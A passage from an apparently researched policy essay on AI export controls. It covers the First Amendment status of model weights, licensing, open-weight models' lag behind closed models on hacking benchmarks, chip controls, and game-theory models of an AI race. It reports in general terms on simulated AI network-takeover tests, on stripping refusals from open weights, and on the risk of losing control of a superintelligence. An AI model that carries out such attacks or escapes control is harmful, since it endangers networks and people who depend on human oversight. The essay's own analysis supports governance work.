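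The second argument seems weaker for weights but stronger for a model's outputs. People use models to write articles, and they read the answers to learn things. Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks a model's answers are not protected speech because no person chose to say them. He still expects courts to apply some scrutiny, as they would if the government restricted loudspeakers. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects text that a person produces with a model, as it does text produced with any other writing tool.

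The Constitution also protects readers. The Supreme Court held in 1965 that Americans may receive foreign propaganda by mail, and it based the ruling on the recipients' rights, not on any right of a foreign government to speak. An American who wants to read a model's account of a war might have a similar claim, regardless of who or what wrote it.

The strength of the free-speech claim therefore differs between publishing a model, renting it out and building it:

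| What the state restricts | The developer's best argument | The state's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Publication is a classic form of speech, and researchers study what they download | Weights instruct a machine, and nobody can recall them |
| Hosted access | Customers use the model to write and to learn | The company sells a service, and other models remain available |
| Training | Engineers exchange ideas through training code and papers | Running chips in a data centre expresses nothing |

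A cap on the computing power used for training would probably be the easiest restriction to defend, because engineers could still discuss every method they know. A ban on publishing weights is harder to defend because it looks like censorship, even if weights aren't speech, and it would stop a university from sharing a model with other researchers. Shutting off all hosted access to a model is probably harder still to defend, since most of what customers would lose is harmless writing and reading.

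A rule that blocks only dangerous answers can face a harder constitutional test than a broader rule that limits the model itself. A rule against instructions for making a virus depends on the content of the text, so it has to meet strict scrutiny. A rule that limits a model because of what it can do, regardless of the ideas it expresses, usually faces an easier test called intermediate scrutiny, under which the government needs an important reason and a substantial connection between the rule and that reason.

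Export controls on AI models could still survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two foreign organisations designated as terrorist, without having to show that either was about to attack. If Congress can forbid such lessons because they might indirectly help terrorists, it can very probably forbid a company from helping someone make a biological weapon.

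### Prior restraint

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. The best-known form is an order not to publish. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government could have won only by showing that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

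A licensing system is also a prior restraint if it covers speech, because people need an official's permission before they speak. Courts can accept it when it has four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal

The June order had none of the first three safeguards in any useful form, and the government never publicly justified it. If a court treated access to Fable 5 as protected speech, it would probably strike the order down. Otherwise, these safeguards would not apply, though a court could still strike down an order that punished a company for its opinions. Judge Lin found that one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic was this kind of retaliation.

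In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections anyway. This would place very little burden on the government, because officials should be able to state their standards and defend a refusal before a judge whether or not a model is speech.

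### Licensing models and classifying research

Mark and Scher examine how courts might treat two stronger policies. One is approval regulation, which would require a company to get permission before training a model, publishing its weights or offering hosted access. The other would classify dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does with research on nuclear weapons. Although they favour both policies, they think neither is possible under existing law.

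Approval regulation could meet the First Amendment's requirements if Congress includes the safeguards, but its main difficulties are in administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from shifting electricity generation away from coal under a vague phrase in the Clean Air Act. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a licensing system for the whole industry would almost certainly count as a major question and is harder to defend than an 18-day order against two models.

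Making rules would also be slow. A new agency would normally have to send a significant rule to the White House budget office for up to 90 days, take public comments for 30 to 60 days, and then send the final version back for up to 90 more. These steps could take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. The agency would also need separate approval to collect the same information from ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher estimate that this approval takes up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268.

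An agency that waited that long would be writing tests for models that companies had already replaced. Agencies can skip some of the steps for military or foreign affairs, or for "good cause". After the attacks of September 2001, an appeals court let the government change the rules on pilots' licences without waiting for comments, even though the change came in 2003. But another court blocked the national mask mandate for public transport, partly because it found that officials had misused the good-cause exception. Congress can avoid these disputes by writing faster procedures into the law.

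ECRA already exempts BIS from most of these procedures, which probably helps explain why the administration used export law. The law was available immediately, and BIS did not have to ask for public comment. But export law covers only exports, so the government had to describe a customer's question to a chatbot as an export.

A licensing law also has to specify when a company gains a right that the government can't take away without a fair procedure. A later version of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* calls this the main due-process problem for licensing. A company still waiting for approval may have no such right, but one that has already launched its model has contracts and paying customers, and a much stronger claim to notice and a hearing before it loses them.

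Classifying research would be far harder to defend. A paper on training methods is ordinary scientific speech, and an order to keep it secret is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The closest precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

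The government had strong evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does, but a paper on how to make training 20% cheaper is many steps away from any disaster, and most readers would use it to build ordinary products. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. Models that can break into computers have since made the danger more concrete, but a court would still want to know why this particular paper would cause direct and immediate harm. An algorithm would also be hard to keep secret, because a researcher can copy it in seconds and test it on rented chips.

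### What the president can do without Congress

The president already has considerable power over exports. BIS can control chips and chip-making equipment, and very probably the transfer of unpublished weights to foreign buyers. It could also put models with specified abilities in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests this as a way to give all developers the same notice of the government's concerns. It would be much better than another private letter, though it would not by itself make hosted access an export.

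Officials can also test models with a company's consent and refuse to buy models they distrust. The Defense Production Act may let officials require companies to report large training runs, as the Biden administration did from 2023 until Trump revoked its order. Nobody challenged that use of the Act in court. But Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for defence, and Mark and Scher doubt that it could justify keeping a model off the market.

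The government needs a new law from Congress to require approval before a company releases a model to Americans, to cap the size of training runs, or to classify privately funded AI research. It also needs one to stop a developer from publishing weights, because the EAR generally exclude published software and technology. To restrict foreign customers' use of a hosted model, the government can keep relying on the June theory, but the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law would give it much firmer authority.

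The June order cut off Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. A company that checked its customers' nationality in advance could obey a similar order and keep selling the same model to more than 300 million people in the United States. The government could not use export law to stop those sales.

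## Whether restricting one country's models contains their capabilities

Even a lawful restriction may achieve little if the people it shuts out soon get the same abilities from someone else. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and the Commerce Department restricted it three days later. On 4 November, 148 days after the launch, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which let anyone with enough hardware download and run it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on three new simulated cyberattacks and found them about equally good, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither could finish the institute's hardest simulation.

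An export control on a closed model can keep a dangerous ability from hostile users only until somebody publishes an equally capable model. After that, it mostly keeps a product from paying customers. How soon such a model is published depends on how fast other developers work, so the control delays it only if it slows them down.

### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in overall ability between open-weight and closed models using the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because another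 29 days had passed without a better open model. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323. Claude Fable 5, the other model in the June order, was the first closed model to reach about the same overall score. Amazon, whose researchers had found the Fable 5 jailbreak, published Ergo's weights 175 days after Fable 5's launch. Export rules generally exempt published weights.

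The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap when it looked at hacking ability alone, using a score that combines several cybersecurity tests. In October the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between GPT-5.4, a March model that scored 157, and GPT-5.5, an April model that scored 162. That is a lag of six to seven months. Two closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

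Part of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from timing. Epoch AI did its count before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, when GLM-5.3 had been out for some time. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, GLM-5.3 was only about five months behind when people could first download it.

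The rest probably comes from what the tests measure, since a model can be close to the frontier overall and still be poor at hacking. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. Yet it scored 32.2% in a British and American assessment of its cyber abilities, while top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One of the tests gives a model a known vulnerability and checks whether it can build a complete attack (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

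However, open models don't always lag further behind closed ones on hacking than they do overall. US government testers at CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, evaluated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. NIST reports that the model matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking, so it lagged by six months overall and four months on hacking.

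The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may tune their models to public tests, or the answers may leak into the training data. Either would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, so three months could underestimate the overall gap. Epoch AI estimates an average gap of four months for 2026.

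AISI has tracked the gap in hacking ability between open and leading models for the longest. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and it had changed little by December. Even when the gap is steady, the danger can grow because open models keep improving. AISI estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months behind can complete tasks about 40% as long as the leader can, and six months later it can complete the tasks the leader can today.

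Uren (2026), who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity, argued in late June that open models had already made the debate over Mythos moot. That did not become true until about four months later. The best open model in late June was GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated well below the strongest American models, and a restriction could still have made a difference during those four months.

### Ten attempts at one attack

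Much of the concern about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came from an AISI simulation called "The Last Ones", in which the model starts inside a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

In the institute's first published runs, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. In later runs, GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six.

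A single success shows that a model can carry out the whole attack without help, and no model had done that before 2026. But ten attempts are far too few to rank the models. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 3% to 56% for two successes in ten, and 7% to 65% for three. Even the later scores of three and six don't show which model is better, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time.

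Small samples are even worse at showing that a model is safe. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten in a row. In July, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or just lost track of a long plan. AISI gives more weight to its 70 shorter tasks, on which GLM-5.2 trailed by four months.

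An attacker who can keep trying may also care more about the price of each attempt than about the success rate. AISI estimates that a full run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. If an open model succeeded once in ten tries at $46 each, a completed attack would cost $460 on average. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, which this simulation does not take into account.

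### How a capability spreads

Other developers can reach the same ability on their own, and an American export control on models does not prevent this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a finished base model by having it practise tasks. Moonshot did this with its own staff and computers, so a licence requirement for Claude could have affected the work only if Moonshot was also learning from Claude.

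An export control has the most effect on distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. A laboratory in Beijing that wants to train on Claude's answers needs many of them, and an order against foreign access cuts off the supply. But the laboratory keeps whatever it has already collected, and it can buy more through a front company in the United States. The June order also lasted only 18 days, so a laboratory that planned to gather answers for six months would have lost a tenth of its time.

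People who steal a model's weights are already breaking the law and would ignore a licensing requirement. If a government orders a model off the market, the weights stay on the developer's machines, where a spy can still reach them. Physical and digital security would help much more, and a government can require it as a condition of a licence, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for data centres abroad.

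Publishing a model's weights is the one way of spreading its capabilities that no one can reverse. The US government might prevent an American company from publishing weights if Congress passed a law and the courts upheld it, but it has no authority over what Z.ai or Moonshot posts online. Others can also build on each published model. Two days after the June letter, according to Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model that it had built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

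Finally, falling costs let more people use existing capabilities. AISI compared DeepSeek's open V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier, on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. Controls on models do not affect this trend, but controls on chips can slow it for countries that cannot buy the chips.

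So an export control on models directly hinders distillation and gives the state some influence over security. It does almost nothing about the other three routes, and Moonshot probably relied mainly on those.

### Where controls can still reach open weights

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest chokepoint for an American model is the moment before publication, while for a Chinese model the US government has to look for something that people need in order to use it.

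Hardware is the best candidate for control. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that its successor uses the same base. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, so a user needs about ten chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. Few criminals own such a machine, but they can rent one by the hour. A government could require cloud companies to check who is renting and to watch for signs of an attack. This would stop careless criminals, but not a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre, and it will become less effective as smaller models gain the same capabilities.

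Some officials wanted to go further and suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. Export law is an odd tool for this, because an American company that downloads Kimi is importing it. The essay opposes a ban but argues that open models should have to meet the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones. The government could enforce such a rule against a company that offers Kimi to American customers, but not against someone who runs a private copy. AISI notes that a person with the weights can often easily remove a model's trained refusals.

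The remaining option is for developers to limit a model's capabilities before publishing it. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training, and Maier calls the company's account of doing so unusually frank for a product launch. The effect was modest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above Kimi K3's 33%.

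Most of the improvement over K3 therefore remained after the removal. Hacking depends heavily on understanding and writing software. Moonshot's customers pay for that ability, so a developer cannot remove it without ruining the product. AISI compared Mythos 5 with the model that Moonshot had deliberately weakened. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could also train the model on the removed material.

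Moonshot's restraint still matters because it shows that a Chinese company will accept a somewhat worse score to limit misuse, even without an American order. Z.ai's two-week delay also matters, although it is short compared with a gap of several months.

### What chip controls have achieved

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, so there are four years of evidence on chip controls, compared with 18 days on model controls. Chips also suit export control much better than models do, because they are physical objects that few companies can make and nobody can download.

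The controls have left China with less computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. They find that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power is a little over two years behind in hardware.

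Chinese models are much less than two years behind. Raschka puts the lag at release at 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap AISI measured in hacking also narrowed while the controls were in force. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that the companies adapt with more efficient algorithms and model designs. Amazon's open model, Ergo, supports the view that chips are only part of the explanation, since it is about three months behind Moonshot's even though Amazon can buy all the chips it wants.

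Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, so its narrowing does not prove, as critics claim, that they failed. With seven times the computing power, Moonshot might have matched or passed Anthropic. The gap also measures only the quality of each developer's best model, not how many copies the developer can run. A laboratory short of chips might train an excellent model but be able to serve only a tenth as many customers, or run only a tenth as many copies to look for flaws. For a state planning a large cyberattack, that shortage could matter more than a two-month difference in quality.

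Smuggling is also evidence for both sides. Companies would not take the risk if the chip shortage didn't hurt them, but every chip that gets through reduces the shortage. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that American policymakers are scrutinising Alice Huang, of the Chinese company Megaspeed, as a possible Chinese government asset. She reportedly helped broker $12 billion in AI chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have ended up in China.

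Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting chips in other countries. The rule that BIS announced on 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass the chips on. Data centres and exporters must find out who owns or controls their customers, and companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

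The rule addresses the largest legal gap in the controls, but any results will take time. The 90 days run until mid-February 2027, and a shortage of rented chips would affect the models that Chinese companies train after that. The rule does not affect the chips already in China or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Just Security concludes that export controls "may buy time" but can no longer determine who leads in AI. That fits the evidence. Chip controls probably slow Chinese developers somewhat and limit how many copies of their models they can run, but the controls have not kept any one ability out of China for as long as a year.

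### What a few months are worth

Delaying attackers' access to a capable model helps mainly if defenders use the extra time. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers get an equally good open model three or six months later. They then exploit every flaw that remains, and each one causes $5 million of damage. The table shows how much the delay helps if defenders repair 0%, 4% or 20% of the remaining flaws each month.

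| Repaired each month | Flaws left after 3 months | Flaws left after 6 months | Gain from a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | $0.12 billion |
| 4% | 885 | 783 | $1.1 billion |
| 20% | 512 | 262 | $3.7 billion |

With no repairs, the same $5 billion of damage occurs six months later, so the only gain is the interest on that money, calculated here at 5% a year. The other two rows include only the damage that repairs prevent. The delay is worth about 30 times more at the fastest pace of repair than with no repairs.

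The middle row is probably closest to what happened in the spring. By late May, about seven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, open-source maintainers had patched 6% of the disclosed flaws, or roughly 4% a month. That rate may understate how fast they patch, since some of the reports had only just reached them.

A restriction can leave more flaws unrepaired than there would have been without it. Suppose an order delays the open model from month six to month seven but takes the closed model away from defenders, who then repair 4% of the remaining flaws each month instead of 20%. When the open model arrives, 751 flaws remain, compared with 262 without the order. A control that lets defenders keep the closed model, as Lutnick's second letter did for some users of Mythos 5, avoids most of this increase.

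Speeding up repairs also removes far more flaws than extending the delay. At a repair rate of 4% a month, a seventh month removes only 31 more flaws, while raising the rate to 20% over the original six months removes 521 more. A government that wants to use the time well would therefore do better to pay for maintainers and testers than to seek another month of restriction.

Security fixes protect users only once they are installed. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, and a victim had to click only once. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so if the update arrives three weeks later, users are at greater risk during those weeks.

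The people doing this work are also running short of time. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October 2026, called "Black October". Cyberattack response teams were under strain, which Lambert reads as a sign that the system was working. He may be right, but a strained system does not get from 4% to 20% a month by itself, and each new closed model will find flaws that the last one missed.

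The estimate applies only to software, which people can repair within weeks. NIST reports that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models do. If an open model could help someone make a dangerous virus, defenders would need vaccines, better air filters and early detection, most of which take years to put in place. Unless a government already had those defences nearly ready, six months would be worth little more than the first row of the table.

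## Whether a state gains by restricting its companies while rivals continue

Many opponents of limits on American developers accept that AI could be dangerous, but object that a limit binds only the country that adopts it. If the United States slows down and China does not, China may build the most powerful systems first, and with less care. The United States would then have given up its lead without making anyone safer.

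Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in 2024. He thought any arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a few months' delay could leave a country behind for good and each side would be tempted to break the agreement and race ahead. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that quotes him, disputes the argument. Hunter Ash, also quoted there, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which a country can own without using and still have available for retaliation. Ash thinks building a superintelligence and using it are "the same action", so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

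China may also have more to gain from an agreement than the United States does. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, argues that China is behind in hardware and foundation models, so it would benefit if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. The paper predicts that the Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China obeyed the limits, and compares this with Germany's conduct under the Versailles Treaty.

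Some people favour racing on safety grounds. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a healthy lead could later "cash in" part of it by pausing at the critical moment to make its systems safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this assumes a government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the US government does. The White House Accord has since asked companies to monitor alignment, but it does not commit the government to slowing down once the country is far enough ahead.

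### How much of a lead a restriction uses up

Restrictions differ greatly in how much they set a country back. By Raschka's measure, the best closed models, which are American, were 93 days ahead of the best open one, which is Chinese, in December 2026. If every American model had to wait 30 days for a review, the lead in released models would fall to about 63 days. It would then stay there, because developers could work on the next model during the review.

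A rule that made American developers work at 80% of their former speed would set them back far more, by about 73 days of progress every year. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the American lead would be gone in roughly 15 months. But Chinese developers might slow down too, since some of their progress depends on learning from American models.

The objection is therefore weak against reporting duties and short reviews but much stronger against a long slowdown by one country. Most of the game theory about states deals with slowdowns or complete halts.

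### When a race between two countries is a Prisoner's Dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, works out when the objection holds. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In its model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI first.

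The country that develops advanced AI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, each loses c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

When both keep to the baseline, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. The difference is what a country gains by breaking away:

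(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If a country gains by accelerating while its rival holds back, the countries face the same Prisoner's Dilemma as the two companies did earlier, and both accelerate. If it loses by doing so, neither country wants to break away from mutual restraint. The race is then a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both accelerate.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. The better chance of winning is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16, so the outcome depends on whether c is above or below 16. The table shows what one country can expect in each case.

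| What the countries do | Expected payoff if c is 10 | Expected payoff if c is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| It holds back alone | 34 | 19 |

If the cost of catastrophe is 10, a country gains 6 by breaking an agreement. If the cost is 25, it loses 9 by doing so, and would therefore keep the agreement without any punishment if it trusted its rival. But if the rival accelerates, the country loses 16 by holding back. With a possible gain of 9 and a possible loss of 16, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is below 36%. If the cost of catastrophe were 100, it could accept a chance of up to 84%.

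In this model, as in the objection, a country never gains by holding back alone, however terrible the catastrophe. In both columns, a country whose rival accelerates does 16 better by accelerating too. Both countries bear the whole of c as soon as either accelerates, so a country that holds back alone gives up its position without becoming any safer.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger, which would change the answer. Suppose the expected damage is 25 if one country accelerates and 45 if both do. A country facing an accelerating rival can then expect a payoff of 15 if it joins in and 19 if it holds back, so it does better to hold back. With these payoffs, holding back is better whenever the second racer adds more than 16 to the expected damage.

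Whether a state gains by restricting its companies while rivals continue depends on how AI development could go wrong. If each hurried project has an independent 20% chance of losing control of its AI, and one failure is enough to ruin both countries, one project creates a 20% risk and two create a 36% risk. If the first AGI determines the outcome and prevents any later one from doing harm, the second project adds much less risk. People who say that unilateral restraint is pointless usually assume this second case, often without saying so.

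### What changes when the game repeats

Countries make these choices repeatedly and can respond to each other's previous choices. Abraham and colleagues also model this. In each round, with probability p, nobody reaches AGI and the game continues. The countries agree to hold back, and if one cheats, the other accelerates permanently from the next round.

A cheat then has only one round of advantage. Leaving aside what the countries earn from AI in the meantime, the agreement holds if

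c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

With the same numbers and a 10% chance that AGI arrives in a given round, c needs to be only 1.6 instead of 16. A cost of 10, which made the single-round game a Prisoner's Dilemma, is easily enough to support an agreement here.

As with companies, secrecy weakens the threat. If the other country takes k rounds to notice cheating, 1 − p becomes 1 − p^k. At a cost of 10, the agreement can withstand nine rounds of undetected cheating. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, the agreement can withstand only one. An agreement therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer, which is also when governments are most likely to want one. If a sprint earns much more from ordinary AI products than careful development does, countries may cheat for that reason alone.

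A second RAND paper reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repeated games. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as able to sabotage each other. Both economies grow fastest if the two cooperate, but in a single game the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Competition gets worse when the game is repeated, when an AGI breakthrough might lead to "wonder weapons", or when striking first is possible. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

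The difference probably comes from what a country can still do after its rival cheats. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the injured country can always speed up and still has an even chance of winning. If a breakthrough might leave it unable to respond, each additional round adds to that risk, and the threat of future punishment does little to deter cheating.

*Why I Think Pause Is Impossible* argues that a pause would need a game that continues indefinitely, whereas a race to superintelligence ends when somebody wins. The race does end that way, but "impossible" is too strong a conclusion. The game in the RAND model also ends when AGI arrives, yet restraint can last if cheating is likely to be detected before then. How quickly a country can detect cheating is a practical question that theory alone cannot settle.

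### A moratorium out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further than RAND and find cases in which a state would pause even if its rival raced. Two of the paper's seven contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the paper gives its formulas, so anyone can check the result.

Each state either races or pauses. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a loss of control costs both states C. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, so its safety level s is 0.85. A state that pauses is perfectly safe but slower. The advantage from racing is b = (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures how uncertain the path to superintelligence is. If P is a state's chance of winning when both behave alike, it will join a rival's pause when

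C ≥ W(1 − e^(−b))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1,

and pause while its rival races when

C ≥ sW(e^b − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

The next table gives the results of these formulas for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1. Each figure is the minimum ratio of the harm from a loss of control to the benefit of a safe victory.

| Leader's chance of winning if both behave alike | Leader joins a pause | Leader pauses alone | Follower joins a pause | Follower pauses alone |
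|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 13.8 |
| 90% | Any cost | 1.0 | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Two equal states that put the cost between 1.6 and 8.9 are in a coordination game, much like RAND's. But if one state has a clear lead, with a 75% chance of winning, and both put the cost at 5, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. If the leader's chance is 90% and the cost is 2, the leader still pauses, but the follower races in the hope of overtaking it. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion, and it is close to what American critics of restraint fear from China.

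These results depend on what the model means by a pause. A leader with a 90% chance of winning still wins about two times in three if it pauses while its rival races, which fits a slower, very careful programme better than a moratorium. If pausing meant a complete halt, the paused state would be certain to lose, and its halt would leave the 15% risk of catastrophe unchanged. It would therefore always do better to race when its rival races, however bad a catastrophe would be. So the model supports careful development by a country that is comfortably ahead much more than it supports a complete halt.

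The figures are also sensitive to σ, which nobody knows how to measure. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the cost at which an equal state pauses alone from 8.9 to 2.2.

Governments act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that they increasingly see the AI race as dangerous. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the safety institutes that followed. Trump has since revoked that order, and we can't infer from public worry how a president would weigh a loss of control against a Chinese victory. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter essay based on the paper, they concede that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth it.

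The essay is more persuasive on why the usual comparison with the atomic bomb is misleading. Unlike a bomb that works as designed, which spares the country that built it, a superintelligence that escapes control threatens its developer as much as the rival, so building it first gives no protection.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Ash believed that deterrence could not hold unless the chance of catastrophe was "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that the figure could be much lower. Call the chance that the winner loses control q, and suppose that this would be d times as bad as winning is good. If neither country builds, nothing changes. A country that builds alone gains 1 with probability 1 − q and loses d with probability q. It has no reason to break an agreement once qd is larger than 1 − q, which means

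q > 1/(1 + d).

Ash's 50% threshold is correct if catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad, a 10% risk is enough to justify restriction, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. Amodei and Musk have both estimated the risk at 10% or more.

This formula does not include how bad losing would be, and the essay treats that as an answer to people who stress how terrible a Chinese victory would be. It answers them only in part. A country that would suffer badly from defeat still has no reason to break an agreement that its rival keeps, but it needs much more confidence that the rival will keep it. With a 20% risk of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back as long as it puts the chance of the rival racing below about 56%, assuming that losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is five times as bad as that,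 the limit falls to about 29%.

A reader of the essay raised another difficulty, that leaders may not value these outcomes the way their countries would. A president or chief executive who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever, which would make d much smaller for that leader.

The essay also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. In the discussion below it, its author agreed that mutual pausing could become the only equilibrium if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster. Here again, the second racer adds to the danger. This also answers Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which argues that it is rational to ignore the risk because the risk is shared and the prize is not. A country can treat the risk as fixed only if its own racing does not increase it. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses similar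 reasoning about pre-emption to explain why the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that the result could be a global catastrophe. That may well describe how the two countries behave, but it does not show that they are right to speed up.

### Racing and the risk of war

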